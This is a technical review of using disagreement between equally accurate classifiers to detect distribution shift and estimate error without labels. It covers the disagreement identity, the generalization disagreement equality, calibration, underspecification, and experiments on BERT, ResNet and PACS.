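# Disagreement among equally accurate models as a signal of distribution shift

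## What disagreement between equally accurate models can and cannot show

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually test it on data that resemble its training data. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on such a test and still have learned different rules. These rules may give different answers on unfamiliar data, and counting how often they do doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Researchers use this count to estimate or bound a model's error after its data have changed, and to flag single inputs or whole batches. The method's main weakness is that models that have learned the same wrong rule agree on wrong answers.

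An experiment with strings of brackets shows both the signal and its weakness. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) to label bracket strings true or false. Half the training strings were properly nested, like (()), and were labeled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labeled false. A network can label all of these correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, so any two could disagree on at most 2% of them. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal counts in the wrong order, such as ))((. Counting gives the label true for all of these and checking the nesting gives false, so a model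 that counts and a model that checks nesting disagree on 100% of them.

Li and colleagues took nesting as the correct rule, so a model that only counts scores zero on the new strings. Sixty-six of the 270 models scored zero, and 61 of them were among the 90 one-layer networks. Any two of those 61 give the same wrong answer on all 1,000 new strings. Two one-layer networks picked at random would both be among the 61 about 46% of the time.

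Models trained on ordinary language also disagree. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and in the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, but their scores varied much more on a separate test of syntax. One category of that test swaps subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy in this category ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the best and worst runs must have disagreed on at least about two thirds of the items. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings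 of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that did better on this kind of sentence used syntactic features, while the ones that failed used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

### Terms

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. A shift is harmful if it lowers a model's accuracy, which depends on the model as well as the data. For example, the new bracket strings sharply lower the accuracy of a counting model but do not affect that of a nesting model.

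The disagreement rate of two models is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes, and the agreement rate is one minus that. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose predictions are compared or averaged.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Underspecification means that models that perform equally well on the training and test data can behave differently elsewhere. The bracket data are underspecified by design. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found underspecification in working systems for medical imaging, language and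 health records, where changing the random seed was enough to alter behaviour on new data.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the shortcut does improve the test score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information that the rest of the image may lack, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use them. Disagreement is a sign of underspecification, but identically trained models should all share this defect, so comparing them would reveal little.

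### The arithmetic of disagreement

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two models on some set of inputs. Let b be the share of inputs on which both are wrong, and s the share on which both are wrong with the same wrong answer. The models can disagree in two ways. Exactly one of them may be wrong, which happens on e₁ + e₂ − 2b of the inputs. Or both may be wrong with different answers, which happens on b − s. Adding the two gives the disagreement rate d:

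**d = e₁ + e₂ − b − s**

With two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so s equals b and the formula becomes d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell use this form, written in terms of agreement, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Measuring d requires no labels, but measuring e₁, e₂ or b does.

Two models sort the same 1,000 inputs into two classes, and each makes 100 errors. Both are 90% accurate in every row below, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

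| Errors in common | Inputs where exactly one model is wrong | Disagreement rate | Half the disagreement rate | Actual error of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Since b and s cannot be negative, e₁ + e₂ is at least d, so the average error rate of the two models is at least half their disagreement rate. This lower bound holds for any pair of models on any data, shifted or not. If two models disagree on 40% of a new batch, their average error rate on that batch is at least 20%.

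Disagreement gives no comparable upper bound on error. In a two-class problem, one of two disagreeing models must be right, which caps their average error at 1 − d/2, where d is the disagreement rate, but at 20% disagreement that cap is 90%. With three or more classes there is no cap, because both models can be wrong on every input at any disagreement rate. Platanios and colleagues point to the underlying symmetry in two-class problems, where replacing every model's error rate e with 1 − e leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so two models that never disagree may be right on every input or wrong on every input.

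The floor can also be far below the actual error. On held-out ID data from MNLI, with no shift, two of McCoy and colleagues' runs disagreed on 6.9% of items on average. This gives a floor of about 3.5%, but the actual error was about 16%. Since e₁ + e₂ was about 32%, b + s must be about 25% by the identity. Because s cannot exceed b, both runs in a typical pair were wrong on at least 12.5% of the items, so more than three quarters of each run's errors were on items the other run also got wrong. All 100 runs gave the wrong label on the same 526 of the 9,815 items. Some of those items arguably have faulty labels, but many do not.

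### Early uses

Using disagreement among models as a signal is older than deep learning. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, trained a committee of models on the same examples and requested the correct label for an input on which the committee split evenly, because that label eliminates the most candidate rules. In 2004 Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, estimated the error of two independently trained classifiers from their disagreement on unlabelled data.

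Madani and colleagues also proved bounds on the expected error e of a two-class learner whose models come from independently drawn training sets. If the disagreement rate is d, e lies between (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2. At 20% disagreement, the bounds are 11.3% and 88.7%. The lower bound is slightly above half the disagreement rate. The upper bound is always at least 50%, and they call it "often not informative". Their extreme case is a learner that gives the same constant answer whatever its training data or input, so its models never disagree but its error can be anything. In their experiments with common learning methods, disagreement did not tend to greatly underestimate error, though they stress that it could.

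### Three jobs for one signal

People ask three different things of disagreement, and a procedure that answers one of them may be no use for the others.

A hospital that adopts another hospital's diagnostic model may need to know whether the model's accuracy on its own patients is 88% or 60%. Disagreement alone gives only a lower bound on the error rate, so estimating the rate itself requires some further regularity that relates the two. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, note that for two networks with the same error, the disagreement rate could in principle lie anywhere from zero to twice that error, though in their image experiments it nearly equalled the error. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, examine how the agreement rates of many pairs of networks change between ID and OOD data. Both approaches give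 an average over many inputs.

A monitoring team must decide from a small batch of recent inputs whether a harmful shift has occurred, without raising too many false alarms. It can do this without estimating the deployed model's error. The Detectron test, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains additional models, called critics, to agree with the deployed model on ID data and disagree with it on the new batch. It then compares their disagreement rate on the batch with the range of rates found when the batch contains only ID data. If the team accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the test raises an alarm when the observed rate exceeds the 95th percentile of that range.

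Disagreement can also help decide whether to trust a model on a single input, such as a scan, or send it to a person. A batch average can't settle this, since a model can be 95% accurate on a batch and still be badly wrong on one item in it. The usual approach is to gather several predictions for the same input and treat a wide spread as a warning, but this works imperfectly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. The predictions came from repeated passes through a single network with random parts switched off, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. Some of the clothing got very low uncertainty, and some of the digits got high uncertainty.

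### Why every method needs an assumption

Unlabelled data alone cannot show whether a model's predictions are correct. Models' predictions, and therefore their disagreement, depend only on the inputs, so both can stay the same when the correct labels change. For the bracket strings, Li and colleagues chose nesting as the correct rule, but the training labels fit counting just as well. If they had chosen counting, the same 66 models would have scored 100% on the same 1,000 strings instead of 0%, and their disagreement rates would have been the same.

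Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this observation in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the exact ID distribution of inputs and labels, and the exact distribution of inputs after the shift. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the shifted data is identifiable only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine how labels depend on inputs in that data. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the shifted data.

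Two assumptions that each look harmless can give very different estimates of a model's error rate, as an invented example shows. A clinic's model calls a patient sick if and only if the patient coughs. Among 1,000 past patients, 100 were sick, and 90 of those coughed, as did 180 of the 900 healthy ones. The model was wrong about 190 people, or 19%. Now the share of patients who cough rises from 27% to 55%. Under covariate shift, a patient who coughs is as likely to be sick as before, one in three, so most of the additional coughers are healthy and the error rate rises to about 37%. Under label shift, the share of sick people changes, while the sick and the healthy each cough as often as before. Half the patients must then be sick, and the error rate falls to 15%. The clinic sees the same share of patients coughing in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a pair of bell curves to prove the general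 point that a method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

A second model would not help the clinic, because its predictions would also be the same in both cases. Unlabelled data from more patients would not help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument for methods that output a set of candidate labels. More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution, but they never show which of the compatible labellings is correct.

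So each method needs an assumption about either the shift or the models. Covariate shift is one assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues note that if it holds, and the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones, one can reweight the labelled ID examples by how much more common each input has become. The bracket strings don't meet the second condition, because no string of that type appeared in training.

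Platanios and colleagues show how assumptions about the models make it possible to estimate error rates from disagreement rates. If two models make independent errors on a two-class problem, b equals e₁ × e₂ and the identity factorises into 1 − 2d = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three models give three such equations for three unknown error rates. If every pair disagrees on 18% of inputs, each model's error rate is 10% or 90%, and it must be 10% if we also assume that the models beat chance. Without independence, there are always more unknown error rates than equations. Platanios and colleagues tested the method that assumes independence on three classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and foods. The estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. The classifiers' errors were far from independent, even though the system's designers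 had tried to make them independent. With a fourth classifier, and the weaker assumption that errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow, the estimates were off by about half a percentage point on average.

Many methods rely on an unstated assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that trusting an estimator because it did well in past experiments means assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift. When they tested three earlier estimators across many benchmarks, the estimates were accurate on average but usually too optimistic, and the gap between estimated and true accuracy widened as true accuracy fell.

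## Choosing a set of models that can disagree

The models should be about equally accurate on ID data, because a difference in accuracy forces them to disagree even if they learned much the same rule. If one errs on 10% of inputs and the other on 15%, they must disagree on at least 5%. The models also need some chance of learning different rules, which depends on what varies between their training runs.

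### Testing for equal accuracy

Two equally good models will rarely get the same score on a finite test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running both on the same inputs and analysing the difference on each input. An input counts +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the values divided by √n, where n is the number of inputs, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

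Suppose two models classify the same 2,000 inputs. Both are right on 1,700, only the first on 100, only the second on 80, and neither on 120. Their accuracies are 90% and 89%. The standard error of the difference is √((0.09 − 0.01²)/2,000), or 0.67 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.3 to +2.3 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give an interval from −0.9 to +2.9. The paired interval is narrower because most of each model's errors are on inputs the other also gets wrong.

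This interval includes zero, but it is also compatible with a gap of two points, so it doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. On a small enough test, the interval for almost any two models would include zero. A better rule is to fix a tolerance in advance and require the whole interval to lie inside it. With a tolerance of two points, this pair fails. On 20,000 inputs with the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.4 points and the pair would pass, even though the gap would clearly not be zero. For nearly equal models, the standard error is about √(q/n), where n is the number of inputs and q is the share on which exactly one model is right. At q = 9%, it takes about 14,000 inputs to get an interval that extends half a point on either side of the estimate.

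Inputs that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent inputs. Miller found that the correct standard error on the reading-comprehension test DROP was three times the naive one. Using more models also makes it more likely that some pair will appear to differ in accuracy by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so about two of the 45 intervals will exclude zero even if all ten models are equally accurate.

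Runs that differ only in their seed are often closer in true accuracy than in test score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 for an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were worse. Developers should drop such runs before counting disagreements. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs of language models, classed a run as an outlier if it scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. The two outlying seeds had also shown sudden spikes in training loss.

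The models should score equally well on the measure that matters in use. The 1.3-billion-parameter language models in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) had fairly stable perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) across random seeds, but their benchmark accuracies varied widely.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard epidemic model, in which an infectious person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the share of the population that is infectious at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. The pair that a fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

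The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. They tested both groups of models on corrupted ImageNet photos and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

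| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' accuracies were over twenty times as spread out on pixelated photos as on clean ones. A run's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its relative accuracy on corrupted photos.

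Models with similar accuracies can still disagree often. The ResNet-50 runs all scored about 26% on ObjectNet, yet pairs of them disagreed on an average of 50.9% of its images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photos from the same classes. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4% to 25.3%. Better pretraining lowered the disagreement rate on both sets, but the shift increased it by a larger factor than for ResNet-50.

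The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, each with a different seed, disagreed widely about one syntactic construction and very little about another that they all handled badly. Their syntax test, HANS, contains 30 kinds of sentence pair. In one kind, the correct answer is that "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" does not entail that the doctors saw the manager. Accuracy on this kind ranged from 4% to 76%. On passives, no run got more than 4% right, and nearly all of them labeled "The senators were helped by the managers" as entailing that the senators helped the managers. Because HANS has only two labels, two runs that are each wrong on at least 96% of the passive items can disagree on at most 8% of them.

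The medical evidence is more limited. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in how fine-tuning began. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Among ten classifiers of skin conditions, performance varied more than sampling noise would readily explain on only one of the four skin types checked (p = 0.03).

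### Where the differences come from

The random seed is the easiest thing to change. It usually determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and, if the model uses dropout, which parts of the network are randomly switched off during training. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, separated the effects of the first two and found that initial weights contributed more to disagreement, though data order mattered more at higher learning rates.

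In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time. On the three tabular datasets, initial weights again produced the most disagreement, and varying all the sources at once added little. On the two image datasets, the sources differed much less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, near-equal models gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the test images. That figure counts an image if any two models in the set differ on it, so it is far higher than the disagreement rate of a typical pair. All of these measurements used ID data.

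Language models may behave differently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), ensembles of 300-million-parameter models gained slightly more from varying the data order than from varying the initial weights, and varying either one alone gave most of the benefit. Varying both takes no extra compute, so there is usually no need to choose between them.

Different random seeds may produce less variety among larger language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds converge again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports a similar trend in the PolyPythias runs. Both results concern next-word probabilities, and models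 that converge on these may still disagree on a task after a distribution shift.

Training each model on a different subset of the data to add variety leaves each model with fewer distinct examples to learn from. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) cites work by Nixon and colleagues in which ensembles built this way did no better than one network trained on all the data.

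Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared larger changes in their own experiment. They paired a ResNet-50 with dozens of other models, all between 74% and 78% accurate on ImageNet, and counted the images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly. The two models disagree on every such image, so their disagreement rate is at least the fraction counted.

| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Exactly one model right | Accuracy of the two combined |
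|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings such as learning rate) | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training method | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training data | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

Two models with independent errors and 76% accuracy would reach about 36%, so even the most different pair shared many errors. Changing the seed gave less than a quarter of that figure, and most hyperparameter changes added little more. The rows do not isolate single causes, because models trained on different data usually also differ in architecture and settings. New data did not always bring a gain. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 12.5%, below the 14.7% of another transformer trained on ImageNet alone.

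Pretraining matters even when only its seed changes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to. They also measured how closely each model's links between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to cluster. Fine-tuning only one of the five copies would have shown a narrower range of behaviour, so any set of models fine-tuned from one foundation model may also understate how much models can differ.

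Simple models can be underspecified as well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many of these variants nearly duplicate one another, and each model used a different choice among the near-duplicates. The models had similar errors on British people but much more varied errors on people from other backgrounds, and a model's error on the first group was only weakly related to its error on the second (rank correlation 0.135).

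More variety among the models can make a shift harder to detect. ALIGN, the most different partner in the table, learned from captioned web images and had no ImageNet training. It and the ResNet-50 already disagree on at least 23% of ordinary ImageNet photos, which can make a modest rise after a shift harder to notice. Re-seeded copies have a lower baseline rate of disagreement but are more likely to learn the same wrong rule. A reasonable set contains several re-seeded copies and one or two models with different pretraining, with a separate ID baseline for each pair. Developers can also train models to differ on purpose.

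### How many models, and at what cost

Training M independent networks takes M times the compute, memory and storage of one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives five as a common number, with diminishing returns beyond it. That number is a guide for averaging predictions, but finding an uncommon rule can take more models. If a fraction p of runs learns a different rule, a set of M runs misses it with probability (1 − p)^M. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, 61 of the 90 one-layer networks only counted, so five picked at random would all share that rule about 14% of the time, and ten less than 2% of the time. If only one run in 50 learned the other rule, a 95% chance of including one would require about 150 runs. For the passives in HANS, even 100 fine-tunings weren't enough to find a different rule.

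Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so pretraining a few models and fine-tuning each one several times is often the best use of a compute budget. After training, estimating a disagreement rate requires running the extra models only on a sample of inputs, while flagging individual inputs requires running them on every input.

The substitutes that need the least compute take several models from a single training run. Fort and colleagues tested saved checkpoints, dropout and several ways of randomly perturbing the final weights. The resulting models could have quite different weights, but their predictions stayed close to those of the original run. Independently trained networks gave more varied predictions at the same accuracy. On photos of house numbers, which are OOD for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the divergence between predicted probabilities was 0.384 for independent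 runs, 0.153 for checkpoints of one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for two methods that sample weights from a bell curve around the final solution.

Fort and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss landscape, meaning the training loss as a function of the weights. Separate runs settle in different low-loss regions, or basins, while samples from one run stay in the same basin. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that the BERT runs that used syntax lie in a separate basin from those that relied on word overlap, which fits this explanation. Checkpoints from one basin would be unlikely to include a model that uses the other rule. A single run can move further through the landscape if its learning rate is periodically raised again. Fort and colleagues found that one such method did well, though it still produced less variety than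 separate runs.

Sampling only the last layer takes even less compute, because all the versions share the rest of the network. They can weigh its features differently but cannot use a feature it never learned to compute. This may be enough to find inputs near a decision boundary, where small changes in the weights alter the answer, but it is a poor way to detect a shortcut that all the versions share. Checkpoints have a milder form of the same limitation, and are most defensible when there is not enough compute for a second full run. Before relying on either method, a developer can train two or three independent networks once and compare how much disagreement rises among them, and under the cheaper method, on data with a known shift. If disagreement rises among the independent networks but hardly changes under the other method, that method will miss shifts of that kind.

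## Estimating error on unshifted data from disagreement

The simplest way to estimate a network's error rate is to train the same kind of network twice and run both networks on unlabelled ID data. The estimate is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes. This method needs only the networks' predictions, so it also works when their weights are secret.

The estimate is exact only if the two networks' errors overlap by a specific amount. In a two-class problem, half of each network's errors must be on inputs that the other also gets wrong. In many image experiments, the overlap is close to the required amount.

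### The evidence from images

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate random parts of a training set until the classifiers made no training errors. They used ResNet18 networks and a kernel method (which classifies inputs by their similarity to training examples) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They also used another kernel method on pictures of clothing, and decision trees on 92 tasks from a public collection. In all of these, the two classifiers' agreement rate was close to their accuracy, even when accuracy was low.

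Another of their experiments suggests why. They relabelled 30% of the cats in the CIFAR-10 training set as objects, then trained a network to sort photos into animals and objects. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and made few additional errors on other animals. Its predictions resembled fresh draws from the noisy labels. If that is true in general, comparing two networks' predictions is much like comparing one network's predictions with the labels.

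When the data is split, each network learns from at most half of it and is probably worse than the one a developer would deploy. Jiang and colleagues instead trained both networks on the same data with different seeds. These networks disagreed only slightly less often than networks trained on separate data. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 images.

| Dataset | What differs between runs | Error | Disagreement |
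|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data and initial weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Initial weights | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data order | 67.9% | 58.8% |

They call the match the generalization disagreement equality (GDE). It also roughly held on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, and when they varied the network's width, learning rate, batch size and other settings. Error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate when the networks had separate training data, and 1.0 to 1.3 times when they had the same data but different seeds. A disagreement rate of 10% between networks that differ only in seed would therefore suggest an error rate of 10% to 13%.

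Across all the settings on CIFAR-10, the R² between disagreement and error was 0.94 to 0.998, and Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, was 0.81 to 0.95. These values are high partly because data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) separates the networks into two groups. Among networks without augmentation that differed only in data order, R² was 0.73 and tau was 0.58, so disagreement is less reliable for choosing between similar training recipes. Averaging over more pairs of networks makes the estimate of the error more accurate. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, the estimate from a single pair was off by about 11% of the error rate on average, and the average of four pairs was off by about 3%.

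The disagreement rate can differ from the error rate even without a shift. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the gap was larger for fully connected networks trained on the whole MNIST set of handwritten digits than for the other networks, but the rates matched when the fully connected networks were trained on only 2,000 examples. On ordinary MNLI items, the error rate of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models was more than twice their disagreement rate.

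### Why calibration implies the equality

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Jiang and colleagues apply this to an ensemble of training runs, treating the share of runs that predict a class as the ensemble's probability for it. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, for every class and every share q, the class is correct for a fraction q of the inputs for which a share q of the runs predict it.

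With two classes, the proof is short. The inputs can be grouped by the fraction p of runs that predict class A, with the rest predicting class B. Within a group, two random runs disagree if one predicts A and the other predicts B, which has probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). Calibration means that A is correct for a fraction p of the group's inputs, and on those a random run is wrong with probability 1 − p. B is correct for the remaining fraction 1 − p, and on those a random run is wrong with probability p. The error rate is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which is also 2p(1 − p). Error and disagreement are equal in every group, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

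Suppose that on each of 1,000 inputs, 80% of runs predict A and the rest predict B. If A is correct for 800 inputs and B for the other 200, a random run makes an average of 160 errors on each group, for an error rate of 32%. Two random runs also disagree on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the inputs. If A were correct for only 600 inputs, the disagreement rate would still be 32%, but the error rate would be 44%.

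The error and disagreement rates are equal on average over the group, but not on any single input in it. A random run has a 20% chance of being wrong on an input where A is correct and an 80% chance where B is correct, while the disagreement rate is 32% on both. Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simpler explanation, in which every run gets easy inputs right and guesses at random on hard ones. That would make the two rates equal on each input, and their experiments ruled it out. The estimate applies to a single run, not to the ensemble's majority vote, which would be A for every input in the group and wrong on only 20% of them.

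With more than two classes, a weaker condition called class-aggregated calibration is enough. It pools all combinations of an input and a class in which the class gets a share q of the votes, and requires the class to be correct in a fraction q of them. If vₖ(x) is the share of runs that predict class k for input x, and Y is the correct class, then for every q that occurs:

**Σₖ P(Y = k and vₖ(X) = q) / Σₖ P(vₖ(X) = q) = q**

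Disagreement can equal error even if the ensemble overestimates the probability of cats and underestimates that of dogs, as long as the two cancel out. The usual measure of calibration checks only the class with the most votes, so a good score on it does not guarantee that disagreement equals error.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a shorter proof of the general case. If a random run predicts a class with vote share q on a random input, a second random run makes the same prediction with probability q. Under class-aggregated calibration, the prediction is also correct with probability q. The agreement rate averaged over all inputs therefore equals accuracy. The proof does not depend on the votes coming from separate runs, so it also applies to two random draws from one network's output probabilities, if those are calibrated.

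Real ensembles are only roughly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues define the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) as the difference between the two sides of the equation, weighted by how often each vote share occurs. They prove that the gap between expected error and expected disagreement never exceeds CACE. On CIFAR-10 with different initial weights, CACE was 9.8 percentage points and the gap was 3.0. On CIFAR-100, CACE was 38 points and the gap was 8.7, so the bound can be very loose. Expected error can also equal expected disagreement without calibration, because calibration errors at different vote shares can cancel out.

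### The need for labels

Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular. The theorem requires calibration on the data being evaluated, and checking calibration requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. Anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper, but suggested that calibration can perhaps be assumed on ID data.

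To test whether calibration is stable, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration on the test images with the least disagreement, then gradually added images with more. CACE and two other measures of calibration error increased as images were added, even on CIFAR-10. The errors were larger on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photos of the same classes to CIFAR-10. An ensemble's calibration is therefore worst where its members disagree most, which is where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

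The same experiment also gives the estimator some support. As Kirsch and Gal added images with more disagreement, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. They accept that this pattern is real but argue that calibration does not explain it. Their objection weakens the theorem as a guarantee more than it weakens disagreement as a rule of thumb, which has to be judged by how well it has worked on similar models and data.

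### The PACS experiment

Disagreement estimates error much less accurately after a distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues compared the two on PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained ten ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 networks on each kind of image and tested them on all four kinds. Each cell gives the average error rate, followed by the disagreement rate.

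| Trained on | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 5.2% / 6.9% | 32.3% / 25.2% | 5.1% / 5.9% | 38.7% / 36.4% |
| Cartoons | 25.6% / 25.3% | 3.0% / 3.8% | 13.6% / 13.3% | 26.7% / 24.0% |
| Photos | 33.2% / 26.5% | 67.2% / 21.0% | 2.5% / 3.2% | 71.8% / 25.0% |
| Sketches | 51.9% / 41.4% | 30.6% / 25.6% | 52.0% / 29.1% | 4.4% / 4.6% |

Jiang and colleagues count three of the twelve shifts as failures: photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos. They say the equality approximately holds for the other nine, though disagreement and error differ by more than ten points in one of them, sketches to art. Disagreement underestimated error in eleven of the twelve shifts.

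Someone without labels could not have identified the failures. The disagreement rate was about 25% in three cases with different error rates: 25.6% for cartoon-trained networks on art, 32.3% for art-trained networks on cartoons, and 71.8% for photo-trained networks on sketches. In the last case, the disagreement identity implies that a typical pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 47% of the sketches. CACE was 0.11 for cartoon-trained networks on art and 0.85 for photo-trained networks on sketches, so it separated these cases, but computing it requires labels.

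Networks trained from random initial weights often deviated more from the equality than pretrained ones, so pretraining was not the main cause of the failures. For example, randomly initialized networks trained on photos had an error rate of 69.0% on art but a disagreement rate of only 43.0%.

A similar gap between error and disagreement appears outside classification. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies ensembles of world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. The models are built on image features that stay fixed during training. By the tenth step, unfamiliar actions had raised the models' physical error to 2.6 times its usual level, but their disagreement to only 1.2 times.

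### When the equality holds

Later work looked for conditions more basic than calibration. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) examined which features 20 ResNet18 networks had learned from CIFAR-10. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks learned it, and the networks classified images with few features more accurately. In a simplified model with these properties, the equality between disagreement and error follows without assuming calibration. They also used the model to construct realistic datasets that break the equality, for instance by merging classes. The equality therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

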